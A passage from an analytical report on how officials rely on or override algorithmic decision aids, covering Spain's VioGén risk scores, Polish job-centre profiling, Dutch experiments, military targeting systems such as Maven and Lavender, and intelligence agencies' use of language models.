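Officers may also be right to accept most scores. Martínez Garay reworks a 2016 study of 407 cases by Juan José López Ossorio, the psychologist in charge of VioGén, and colleagues. The software had put 211 of the women in the lowest risk category, and three of them reported new violence within three months. An officer who accepted all 211 scores would have been right about 208 of them by this measure. Of the 196 women at higher levels, 17 reported new violence. The other 179 scores look like false alarms, though police protection may have prevented some attacks, and officers could not have lowered those scores.

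These numbers depend on how long the researchers waited, and they include only reported violence. Across the whole sample, 20 women had reported new violence after three months and 49 after six.

### The killings and the ministry's answer

Public criticism of VioGén has centred on women killed by their partners after being scored as low risk. In 2022 police in Madrid scored Lobna Hemid's case as low risk and she went home without further protection. Her husband, whom they had held overnight, killed her seven weeks later. Techdirt's *Spain Is Using AI For Domestic Violence Risk Assessment* (2024) quotes this case from a New York Times investigation, which also found that about 8 per cent of women scored at negligible risk and 14 per cent of those at low risk had reported further harm.

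A low score can also influence people who never saw the form. In February 2018, a psychologist whom AlgorithmWatch calls Itziar P. went to the police in Castellón to report her husband's threats, and she brought recordings. The police rated the risk as low. A judge then refused to stop the husband from seeing their two daughters, partly because of that rating, and seven months later the husband killed both girls.

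Individual deaths cannot show how well a risk score works, since any system that sorts hundreds of thousands of cases will miss some. A leaked judicial document that *El Mundo* published in 2014 is more informative. Of 15 women killed that year after reporting their aggressor, 14 (93 per cent) had been in the two lowest risk levels. Those levels held 94 per cent of active cases in 2015, the earliest year in the audit's figures, so the share of deaths is roughly what one would expect if the score of that time carried no information about homicide. However, 15 deaths is a small sample, and protection may have saved women at the higher levels.

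VioGén's designers did not build it to predict killings, and López Ossorio put the chance of a woman being killed after reporting at about one in ten thousand. Martínez Garay thinks critics should be cautious because any attempt to predict such rare events produces many false alarms. She found the available data consistent with the ministry's claim that VioGén reduces repeat violence. Her main complaint is that outsiders cannot properly examine the system because it is secret. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of the New York Times investigation, reports that the government refused to open the algorithm to an outside audit.

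The ministry rejects the charge that an algorithm decides, saying that the officer does. Under *Instrucción 1/2025*, the officer makes the final decision, agreeing or disagreeing with the system based on the available information and her own knowledge and experience. The system does not use machine learning or adjust its own cut-offs. The ministry's account of formal authority is accurate, except that an officer who thinks a score is too high cannot act on that view. It does not show how often, or how well, officers use their authority.

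The ministry has nevertheless made substantial changes. A new platform, VioGén-2, launched in October 2024, according to the Ministerio de Política Territorial y Memoria Democrática's *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure* (2025), and new rules followed in mid-2025. The rules abolish the "no apreciado" level, so cases that would once have received that label now start at low risk. The ministry says the name was inconsistent with some cases in which the man later committed serious assaults. With this explanation, the ministry concedes part of what victims' groups had argued for years.

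Other changes affect the officer's judgment more directly. The officer must try to check the woman's account against other sources, keep "not known" answers to a minimum, and may redo the assessment for up to 72 hours before it becomes final. Police must also tell the woman her risk level and the main reasons for it, so she can point out a mistake. The system has also continued to spread. On 30 May 2025 the ministry and Andalusia signed an agreement to bring the region's own units into it, which the Boletín Oficial del Estado published in June.

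### Polish job centres

Poland's labour offices had an even lower override rate. From 2014, clerks interviewed each unemployed person and entered the answers into a computer, which assigned the person one of three profiles. The profile determined the kinds of help the person could get. Clerks could change it, but Jędrzej Niklas, who had studied the system with the Polish digital-rights group Panoptykon, reported that they did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases.

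The reasons he gave were lack of time, fear of repercussions from supervisors, and a belief that the computer was objective. Only the last resembles automation bias. A clerk who is short of time may doubt the profile but not check it, and one who fears repercussions may accept it knowing it is wrong. Nobody has established how much each reason contributed, so a manager cannot tell from the rate which remedy to choose.

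Poland's government abandoned the system in 2019 after losing a legal challenge brought by the country's human rights commissioner. In June 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal had ruled that the government regulated the profiling by ministerial order when the constitution required a statute. The court did not have to decide whether clerks had deferred too much to the system.

Both systems fit the second of the five steps from adoption to dependence, since the machine's result stood unless an official overruled it. The fear that Polish clerks described fits the fifth, in which objecting becomes risky. The Spanish evidence for the third step, the loss of other sources of judgment, is harder to interpret. According to AlgorithmWatch, the 2004 law called for teams of psychologists, social workers and forensic doctors to assess cases, including by examining the aggressor directly. The authorities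 set up several such teams, but austerity after the 2008 financial crisis sharply reduced the effort. Spain therefore lost some of this other judgment because of budget cuts, not because officers had grown used to the software. VioGén also does not fit the first step well, because it originated in a law to protect women, not a plan to save money.

### What an override rate leaves out

Suppose a system produces 100 scores, 15 of them wrong, and officers change five. Assume that changing a wrong score corrects it and changing a correct score makes it wrong.

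| | All five changes hit wrong scores | The five changes are random |
|---|---|---|
| Original errors corrected | 5 | 0.75 |
| Original errors that survive | 10 | 14.25 |
| Correct scores spoiled | 0 | 4.25 |
| Wrong scores at the end | 10 | 18.5 |

In the random column, each score has a 5 per cent chance of being changed, so on average officers correct 5 per cent of the 15 errors and spoil 5 per cent of the 85 correct scores. This leaves more errors than if they had changed nothing. In the other column, the override rate is also 5 per cent, but the officers remove a third of the errors.

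Under a rule like VioGén's, officers may raise risk scores but not lower them, so even an officer with perfect judgment cannot correct a score that is too high. If 15 of 100 scores are wrong, ten too high and five too low, she can correct at most five, and her best possible override rate is 5 per cent.

Measuring calibrated reliance requires knowing how often officials change a wrong score and how often they leave a correct one alone. Both rates depend on finding out afterwards which scores were wrong, which is difficult when a score triggers protection that may prevent the event it predicted.

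Staff on the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used a risk score to help decide which calls to investigate, and for a time a computer fault caused the tool to display some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova later compared those scores with the correct ones in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even where overriding it needed a supervisor's approval. They could not see the correct score, so they must have drawn on other information about the family. This is some of the best evidence that officials can use a score without deferring to it completely, but it comes from one office, where staff also had the call itself and the county's records to work from.

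### The Dutch experiments

In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested whether officials accept a machine's advice more readily when it fits a stereotype, which they call selective adherence. This would be worse than plain deference in one respect, because the official's prejudice would carry the authority of a neutral calculation.

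Researchers ran three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, the third with civil servants. Participants made a fictional decision about teachers' jobs, using predicted scores that conflicted with other evidence about the teachers. Some learned that an algorithm had produced the prediction, and others that human experts had.

In all three experiments, participants followed the algorithm's prediction no more often than a human adviser's. This counts against a general tendency to defer to computers over people, but it does not show that participants judged well. Unlike Skitka, who had compared people with and without an aid, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared two kinds of adviser, and participants may have trusted both too much.

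The second experiment also varied whether the low-scoring teacher came from an ethnic minority that faces negative stereotypes. Participants followed the prediction more often when it matched the stereotype. This effect was similar whether the advice came from an algorithm or from experts, so the algorithm neither created nor removed the bias.

The civil servants did not show selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that they may have been unusually alert to discrimination because the experiment took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. In that scandal, the tax authority, with the help of a risk-scoring algorithm, wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, many of them from migrant backgrounds. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment had no comparison group from before the scandal. Civil servants may instead differ from the public, or the effect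 in the second experiment may be less stable than it looked. Selective adherence among officials is therefore a reasonable suspicion but has not been established.

Later work suggests that the effect extends beyond stereotypes. In *"Just like I thought"* (2023), Friso Selten, Marcel Robeer and Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen gave Dutch police officers a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The officers tended to follow recommendations that agreed with their own first judgment, and explaining a recommendation did not make them trust it more. Officers who follow advice this way would catch some of the system's errors, but its recommendations would seldom lead them to correct their own.

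In 2025, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, a larger test with about 1,400 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Participants made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system that was either fair or discriminatory, and they were equally likely to follow its advice in either case. They were making the kinds of decisions they knew from work, which partly answers the objection that such experiments use novices, though they were not public officials.

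An average override rate can hide selective overruling. Spanish police might, for example, raise the risk level for 5 per cent of women overall but for far fewer of those born abroad. Martínez Garay found signs, in data she describes as incomplete, that women born outside Spain receive less protection or less effective protection. The cause could be the system's weights, how officers fill in the form for a woman who speaks little Spanish, whose scores they choose to raise, or what the police do afterwards. Separating these causes would require anonymised records of the automatic level, the officer's final level and any later violence, broken down by country of birth.

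## Military decision aids: a crisis exercise, experiments and use in war

Armed forces use decision-support systems to help choose what to attack, often with far less time to check the output than a Spanish police officer has. A person still gives the order, but the software gathers the intelligence, suggests targets and lays out ways of striking them, so much of the judgment may be made before that person sees the options. The public evidence on how people respond to these systems is mixed. It includes an expert workshop, two survey experiments and reporting from two wars.

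### From sensor data to a suggested strike

*Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) sorts the tasks that governments and vendors have proposed for military decision aids into awareness, planning and prediction. Awareness includes mapping enemy forces and spotting unusual ship movements. Planning includes choosing artillery targets, matching weapons to them and generating "courses of action", the military term for alternative plans. Predictions range from when a machine part will fail to whether a country will become unstable.

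Predicting an enemy's next move is much harder than predicting a missile's path. A missile follows known physical laws, whereas an enemy's move depends on people who are trying to be unpredictable, and no amount of data removes that uncertainty. Commanders also receive models that researchers have not adequately validated. Probasco and colleagues add that few battlefield models have been adequately validated apart from those based on physics.

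In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe how analysts might use an AI system to plan a strike. The analysts ask the system to find and rank targets in an area. It draws on intercepted communications, satellite images and civilians' social media posts to produce a list, which shows a confidence level, sources and an estimate of the harm to civilians for each target. An analyst picks a target and asks for strike options, and the system pairs available aircraft or missiles with suitable munitions. Then new intelligence suggests that the target is about to move. The analyst asks for options that use only what is already nearby, and the revised plan uses a munition with a larger blast radius. The commander and a military lawyer must weigh the chance that the target escapes against the added danger to civilians.

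The commander can refuse to strike, but by the time she decides, software has already selected the candidate sites, ranked them and estimated how many civilians a strike would kill. She would need information from outside the system to notice that a site is missing from the list or that the estimate rests on an old photograph.

### A gap in the rules

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, covers fully autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons systems. Rosen and Anderson-Samways note that it does not cover software that analyses intelligence or recommends targets. Such software does not fire weapons, and policymakers have largely presumed that it leaves human judgment intact. Rosen and Anderson-Samways reject that presumption because the software shapes the options before people judge them. They want the Pentagon to extend the directive so that one named person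 answers for each engagement, people review every AI-generated target at each stage, and auditors can reconstruct how the system reached its output.

Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University, reads American policy more broadly, taking its requirement of "appropriate levels of human judgment" to cover all military AI. In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) also warns that having a person oversee a machine can create a false sense of security. Navy F/A-18 pilots, for example, keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because manual correction makes a crash more likely. She would rely more on testing, training and procedure.

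The catapult example applies only partly to targeting, because engineers can test a launch many times against a known right answer, and nobody can do that when judging whether a particular building is still a barracks. But Kahn's warning applies to a rule that people must review every target at every stage. If the number of targets rose and the number of reviewers did not, the reviewers would end up rubber-stamping targets.

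The laws of war bind a commander whatever software she uses, but the rules written specifically for AI have gaps. Kahn notes that two international texts mention automation bias: a political declaration on responsible military use of AI, and the draft from United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. The declaration calls for training people who use or approve military AI, but it is not legally binding. Brian Hudson points out in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) that no American rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after a strike causes grave civilian harm.

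### The Taiwan exercise

In *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024) describe a workshop they ran at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington. They wrote a scenario in which China blockades Taiwan, then asked experts on technology and the region how advanced AI would affect the American response. At one point they offered the group a hypothetical AI assistant that could propose military courses of action and explain their likely consequences.

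The experts did not defer to the AI assistant, but treated it as one more source of advice that they needed reasons to trust. They immediately wanted to know how it worked and the reasons for its recommendations, and to compare its advice with that of the people around the table. Chivvis and Kavanagh concluded that AI might slow a crisis decision, though its advocates usually promise speed. Other parts of the scenario could also cause delay, such as a fake video of Taiwan's president under arrest, or doubt about whether a person or a machine had ordered a Chinese move.

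Chivvis and Kavanagh concluded that AI may break groupthink by suggesting options nobody has raised, attacking the group's preferred plan as a red team would, or checking that members have considered the main alternatives. It may also deepen groupthink when the group believes the system knows best. One expert compared having an AI in the meeting to having Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, at the table, because his standing could make a junior analyst think twice before disagreeing. Chivvis and Kavanagh expect this pressure to grow when time is short, and they doubt that keeping a human in the process would be enough to counter it.

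AI may reduce or cause anchoring, the tendency to fixate on the first option presented, depending on when a group sees its output. Chivvis and Kavanagh suggest that AI could reduce anchoring by widening the range of choices. But if the group sees the AI's list before anything else, that list can become the anchor, much as a directive leader's opening view can. A group whose members first wrote down their own options would be better placed to use the AI's.

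Chivvis and Kavanagh also expect the agency that owns the system to gain influence. Developers build their assumptions into software, and the Defense Department has more money for software than the State Department. In a crisis, then, the most capable system might well be the military's. Even without groupthink, diplomats could object loudly and still spend the meeting arguing over options generated by the Pentagon's software.

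A workshop like this can reveal mechanisms that planners had overlooked and show how informed people first react to a new tool, but it cannot show how common either effect on groupthink would be. Chivvis and Kavanagh do not give the number of experts, there was no comparison group without an AI, and the assistant was hypothetical. The experts may also have asked their questions because the assistant was new to them. Berger and Luckmann's account of routine implies that officials who joined after such an assistant had become normal would be less likely to ask them.

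### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) measured how much people relied on AI in a simple military task. The study surveyed about 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Participants used features such as tail shape to decide whether an aeroplane belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's.

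Participants first did five practice rounds and learned how well they had done. In the ten test rounds that followed, some features were hidden and participants had only seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied who gave the advice, whether the adviser had completed extensive testing and training or was still going through it, and whether the advice was right. Because participants answered before seeing any advice, the researchers could tell when it changed a judgment.

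Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they received advice. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated rate was 20 per cent among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent in the middle of the scale and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as distrust among novices, overconfidence among people who know a little, and better-balanced reliance among people who know a lot. The peak is close to the average score, so the typical participant was among the most likely to change an answer on an AI's advice.

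Changing an answer is right when the advice is right, so a more telling measure is the share of changes that were correct. Among people who had done badly in practice, that share rose from about half to nearly 70 per cent as their background in AI increased. The experiment did not assign people to learn about AI, however, so it cannot show that teaching them would have the same effect. The curve is also shallow, and all the factors in the main analysis together explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in who changed an answer.

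A fully trained human analyst persuaded people more often than a fully trained algorithm. The algorithm persuaded them more often only when both advisers were still in training.

The participants were members of the public, and soldiers might behave differently. To test this, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task in May 2025 to 236 cadets at West Point, which trains US Army officers. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Its main results use only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

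| | Cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rejected correct AI advice, by the researchers' count | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow wrong advice from an AI. They also paid more attention to how well tested an adviser was, changing their answers nearly twice as often for a fully trained one as for one still in training, while comparable members of the public made almost no distinction. Both findings are evidence against the fear that soldiers will follow AI advice blindly.

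Kahn and colleagues conclude from the last row of the table that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups, but the figures in that row are probably too high. The 236 cadets did five easier rounds each, and about 44 per cent of all rounds came with AI advice, so roughly 519 of the easier rounds should have included it. The analysis contains 516, so it seems to include nearly every such round, even those in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right, saw that the AI agreed and kept her answer would then count as having rejected good advice.

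It is also unclear why the cadets did better. West Point teaches all of them about AI, and Kahn and colleagues think this may have helped. The cadets' advantage remained after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI, but a person's background in AI did not predict errors. Fewer than half of the invited cadets volunteered, and those who did took the test three years after the public, with ChatGPT released in between. Kahn and colleagues argue that the three-year gap matters little, since recognising an aeroplane does not depend on knowing about technology, though how much people trust an algorithm might.

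The experiment also left out much of what makes military work difficult. The cadets had no superior waiting for an answer and no queue of targets, and nobody would die if they were wrong. The experiment tested commission errors but not omission errors, in which people miss what the machine did not flag.

Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that standing procedures could cause harm even if individual officers were well calibrated, if those procedures call for more trust in a system than it deserves. This has happened with older technology. In 2003, Patriot missile batteries were involved in two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to an error in an automated aid and partly to an established practice of leaving the system on its automatic settings. Trusting a system too little can be worse. In 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner,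 killing 290 people. By Kahn and colleagues' account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

### Lavender

The most disputed case from an actual war is Israel's Lavender system. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call published an investigation based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. According to the officers, Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the target was a man. The officers said they knew the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. If both figures are right, it wrongly marked some 3,700 people.

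The Israeli military rejected this account in a statement that the Guardian published. It denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict who was one. It described the software as a database for cross-checking intelligence sources, and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently.

Citing a Washington Post investigation from December 2024, Kahn and colleagues also judge that the original story's claim of reviews lasting only seconds was probably wrong. They think the military's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept.

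The officers' testimony is direct evidence of how some people worked, but it is anonymous and may not be typical. The military's statement describes its rules, but an analyst can break a rule or follow it in a few seconds. Neither source establishes how long reviews usually took or how many names analysts rejected. If Kahn and colleagues are right about commanders' choices, more of the responsibility lies with commanders, but an analyst checking a single name still cannot change the threshold that put it on the list, just as a Spanish officer using VioGén cannot change its cut-offs.

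The number of targets generated also does not show how carefully they were reviewed. Tech Brew reports that a former Israeli military chief of staff said one of the military's AI systems, which the article does not name, could generate around 100 targets per day, compared with about 50 per year previously.

### AI tools in the war against Iran

The United States has been much more open about using AI since it and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Its main tool was Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources to identify and rank targets. Patricia Brennan, a US Air Force officer, writes in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* that Anthropic's Claude, a large language model, worked inside Maven as an additional reasoning layer. Fortune (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the military used Claude in the attack,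 although President Trump had told agencies to stop doing business with Anthropic. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign as head of US Central Command, said in a video in March that AI could do in seconds work that had taken hours or days, but that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to DefenseScoop. In April he said again that humans were always in the loop, according to The Morung Express' *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*.

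These statements establish the official policy, but not how long reviewers had, what they could see besides the system's output, or how many of its suggestions they rejected. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* is suitably careful in saying that officers "supposedly" review every target. In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval might not be enough to ensure control.

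The pace of the strikes does not show how long people spent reviewing each target. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but many teams can work at once, and planners may have examined some targets long before the war. Staffing might be a better clue. According to Kahn and colleagues, before 2026, 20 people in an American army corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had needed more than 2,000. This is an impressive gain, but it leaves far fewer people who might notice a mistake.

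Maven's accuracy during the war is not public. In American military tests cited by Tech Brew, it correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time as of 2024, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Because of their age, those results are weak evidence of how accurate the version in use two years later was.

Interviewed by O'Connor (2026) in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, argued that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. His criticism would hold even if every target were correct. In July, Cooper reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, yet Iran was still fighting in November. A system that finds and ranks targets helps people choose what to hit next, but someone outside the system has to raise the framing question of whether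 more strikes would help end the war.

### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. The Trump administration initially blamed Iran without giving evidence, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026). American officials have since confirmed to several news organisations that the United States was involved. By late November the Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation.

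The fullest account comes from officials who described that investigation to Bloomberg in September. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) summarised the reporting in *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026). The military had listed the site as a military facility years earlier. By 2018, commercial satellite images showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. American intelligence analysts noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it, but in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven, and some expected it to flag old or inconsistent information about potential targets. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

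If this account is right, staff made an omission error like those of the students in Skitka's flight simulator. They seem to have trusted Maven to do a job that its maker says was never its responsibility. The West Point experiment could not test for this error, so its encouraging results offer little reassurance here.

How much the AI contributed is less clear. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed a person had made the final decision. Both accounts may be true, but neither shows whether anyone checked the recommendation. The newsletter headline *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026) overstates the AI's role, since investigators reportedly found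 several causes, including bad intelligence, old images and staffing cuts.

Outdated records can lead to deaths even when no AI is involved. The United States said it bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 because it relied on old maps and faulty databases. Larry Lewis, who has advised the American government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such casualties often come from assumptions nobody challenges, and that AI can speed up such errors if it merely copies existing practice. He thinks the most important thing is for someone to check the results afterwards.

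The Iran war best fits the first of the five steps from adoption to dependence, because commanders valued Maven above all for saving time. Without a record of the suggestions officers rejected, it is impossible to judge whether Maven's suggestions became the default. Other sources of judgment did shrink, but managers chose to make the reported staffing cuts, so the cuts do not show that analysts lost their skills by using the software. There is also no public evidence that anyone was penalized for objecting. The analysts who spotted the school in 2019 recorded it, but in a system that was not connected to the database that still listed the site as a military target.

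## Intelligence agencies: when a language model helps to frame the assessment

Intelligence analysts write assessments, papers that tell political and military leaders what is probably happening abroad and why. Large language models can now help with nearly every stage of this work, including the first, when an analyst chooses a question and decides which explanations to consider. Mistakes at that stage are hard to catch because a reviewer can't check an explanation that nobody considered. The mistake about the site at Minab was easier to catch, since anyone who looked at a recent photograph could have seen that it was a school.

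### How an assessment is made

In *ai and expertise*, Martin, the pen name of a counterintelligence analyst, describes intelligence as a form of delegation. Policymakers cannot sit in on another government's meetings, so they rely on others to gather information and interpret it. An analyst who asks a model for possible explanations delegates part of that interpretation again.

An assessment starts with a question, usually from a policymaker. The analyst lists possible answers, or hypotheses, and tests them against evidence from agents, satellites, intercepted messages and public sources. She then writes a draft. Senior colleagues review it and other agencies comment on it before it goes to its readers. These stages overlap in practice.

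In the United States, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets the rules for this work. As McMahon (2024) explains, they go back to a 2004 law that Congress passed after inquiries into the September 11 attacks and the false intelligence on Iraqi weapons. The main text is Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards*, which dates from 2007 and took its present form in 2015. Three of its requirements matter most here.

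- **Sources.** Analysts must describe how good their sources are, and separate what the sources reported from their own assumptions and judgments.
- **Uncertainty.** They must express likelihood in fixed terms. "Likely", for example, means 55 to 80 per cent, and "roughly even chance" means 45 to 55 per cent. They must also explain what causes the uncertainty.
- **Alternatives.** They should identify and assess plausible alternative hypotheses, especially when the uncertainty is large.

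The standards are imprecise in places. National Intelligence University researchers found that agencies apply confidence levels such as "high confidence" inconsistently because the directive never defined them. The rule on alternatives doesn't specify who should think of them, or when. A companion directive, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements*, calls for a citation wherever a judgment or an alternative hypothesis depends on a source. These citations help a reviewer check the hypotheses in the text, but they don't help her identify any that are missing.

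ODNI's Directive 505, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), keeps staff responsible for analysis that draws on AI and requires that they be able to challenge and reject the AI's findings. Agencies must tell recipients when AI has produced or "substantially influenced" the data they receive, unless security prevents it. It is unclear whether a model has substantially influenced an assessment if it suggested the hypotheses but the analyst wrote every sentence.

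Another standard, which ODNI signed on 2 December 2024 according to Federal News Network, governs how agencies cite public and commercial data, including AI-powered services. It covers AI-generated reports and generative systems, according to MeriTalk's *ODNI unveils new open source data, AI services guidelines*. Citations work well for a statement taken from a model, but poorly for a list of possibilities that shaped the analyst's thinking without being stated in her text.

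### What the CIA does with AI

Most public information about the CIA's use of AI comes from its own officials. In May 2024, they insisted that generative AI would never replace human analysts (Fortune, 2024). Linda Weissgold, who had retired as the agency's head of analysis the year before, described an older system that alerted analysts outside working hours. The alerts could include a request to come in and look at something, but no details of what had happened, because those were classified.

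The agency's plans are now much more ambitious. On 9 April 2026 its deputy director, Michael Ellis, announced AI "coworkers" for analysts, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). The coworkers will help to draft key judgments (an assessment's main conclusions), edit text, flag trends and compare drafts with tradecraft standards. Ellis said the agency had run more than 300 AI projects the previous year, and that officers would manage teams of AI agents within a decade. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reports that the coworkers will be in all of the agency's analytic platforms within two years.

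Ellis also disclosed that the CIA had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor describes the report as written without human involvement, and The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, citing Politico, calls it fully autonomous. Neither description makes clear whether a person checked the report before anyone relied on it.

Ellis promised that the coworkers "won't do the thinking for our analysts". But whoever drafts the key judgments decides which conclusion comes first and which becomes a footnote. Sorting the incoming material matters too, because a report ranked near the bottom is unlikely to prompt a new question that day. *Spies adopt AI but doubts arise about its reliability* quotes Israel Soong, deputy director of the CIA's Office of AI, imagining agents that have triaged the overnight intelligence before an officer's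 morning coffee.

In *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, the CIA's director, Ratcliffe (2026), complained of a culture that had put process ahead of speed. Buying new technology and clearing it for security had often taken three years or more, and he wants most purchases done within six months. He said the agency would take "smart risks" and correct course as needed, but that good intelligence would always need human judgment. His remarks fit the first of the five steps from adoption to dependence, in which time pressure drives adoption. Three years is a long time to wait for software, and the remarks don't show that the agency skipped any evaluation.

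Some policymakers may soon need analysts less. *AI is speeding up intelligence but not the system around it*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, cites a platform called Osiris as evidence that policymakers are beginning to work with intelligence interactively. A policymaker who does this chooses the framing with the software's help, perhaps before any analyst has seen the question.

### Pfaff's argument

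In June 2026, Debora Pfaff, a research professor at the National Intelligence University, set out the case for concern in *Studies in Intelligence*, the CIA's journal. She argues that earlier technology mostly gave analysts more data and faster searches, while a generative model takes part in the reasoning. Long before there is a conclusion to check, it affects how analysts understand the problem and which options they see. A colleague can also do this, but a model can do it again at every later stage and for every analyst in the building.

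Pfaff expects several effects. Analysts may give a model's prose too much weight because it sounds authoritative, and the model can produce many hypotheses that are convincing but wrong. It may also pull analysts towards the most common interpretation, which would work against standards meant to protect dissent. Junior analysts learn judgment partly by arguing over drafts with experienced colleagues, and they may have fewer of those arguments if a model supplies the first answer. Reviewers have to judge reasoning that is partly the analyst's and partly the model's. Pfaff thinks analysts under time pressure end up judging the model's interpretation of the evidence instead of forming their own.

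Two of these effects closely match later steps in the five-step account. The loss of mentoring would shrink other sources of judgment, and the analyst who rules on machine output has a redefined job. But Pfaff's article is a short research note that ran no experiment and counted no cases, so it explains how these steps could happen in an intelligence agency without showing that they have.

Her supporting claim that AI cannot think or generate new knowledge is weak. She backs it with a language model's answer to the question, but a model's description of itself is poor evidence of what it can do. Her main argument doesn't need the claim, since a model with excellent ideas would influence analysts more than one with bad ideas. The debate is also older than she may seem to suggest. *We Have Been Here Before* (2026), in the same issue, quotes a 1960 article from the journal by Joseph Becker,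 who was confident that computers did not think because they only ran through predetermined operations.

Some outside evidence supports her fear of deference. Defense One (2026) reported in March on research from the Wharton business school, which found that people using language models spent less and less time scrutinising the results. They relied on the AI's judgment even when they knew it was wrong. That is worse than what Skitka saw in her flight simulator, where the students may not have noticed the contradiction. But the finding concerns users of language models in general, and trained analysts may do better, as the West Point cadets did.

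In *Judgment Under Tempo*, Edmondson, an analyst at the Office of Naval Intelligence, makes a related argument about digital systems as a whole. Edmondson thinks that platforms which reward speed and easily readable output gradually make deep understanding harder to sustain, and that the damage rarely appears as an immediate error. If so, a year without obvious errors is weak evidence that an agency's understanding is intact. The delay also makes the argument hard to refute, because its supporters can always say the failure is still to come.

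Pfaff makes five recommendations:

1. Analysts should mark which parts of a product came from AI and describe the prompts they used.
2. Agencies should require dissent, devil's advocacy and alternative analysis, so that people remain at the centre.
3. They should combine several models with human judgment, so that analysts don't all end up in the same place.
4. They should train analysts to evaluate AI output and recognise its limits.
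5. They should keep audit logs and, after a mistake, find out whether an AI-derived judgment contributed.

The first and fifth would do the most to address framing, because a record of the prompt lets a reviewer see what the analyst asked for. Directive 505 already requires agencies to audit their AI for performance and compliance, but a model can pass such an audit and still have steered an assessment wrong. The third helps only to the extent that the models differ. The second depends on timing, because a devil's advocate who arrives after the draft is written may spend the meeting attacking the hypotheses already in it.

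### A fourth hypothesis

An invented case shows how this could happen without anyone breaking a rule. A major grain-exporting country closes its largest port without giving a reason. The cause is a chemical leak, which the government is hiding.

An American analyst asks a language model what the government is trying to achieve. Because she asked for a purpose, all three of its answers are purposes: pressure in a trade dispute, cover for a naval exercise, and an attempt to break a dockworkers' strike.

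| Stage | What happens | How the leak could have come in |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The analyst asks what the government wants | She asks what could have caused the closure |
| Hypotheses | She weighs only the model's three | She writes her own list first, or asks a colleague who covers industry |
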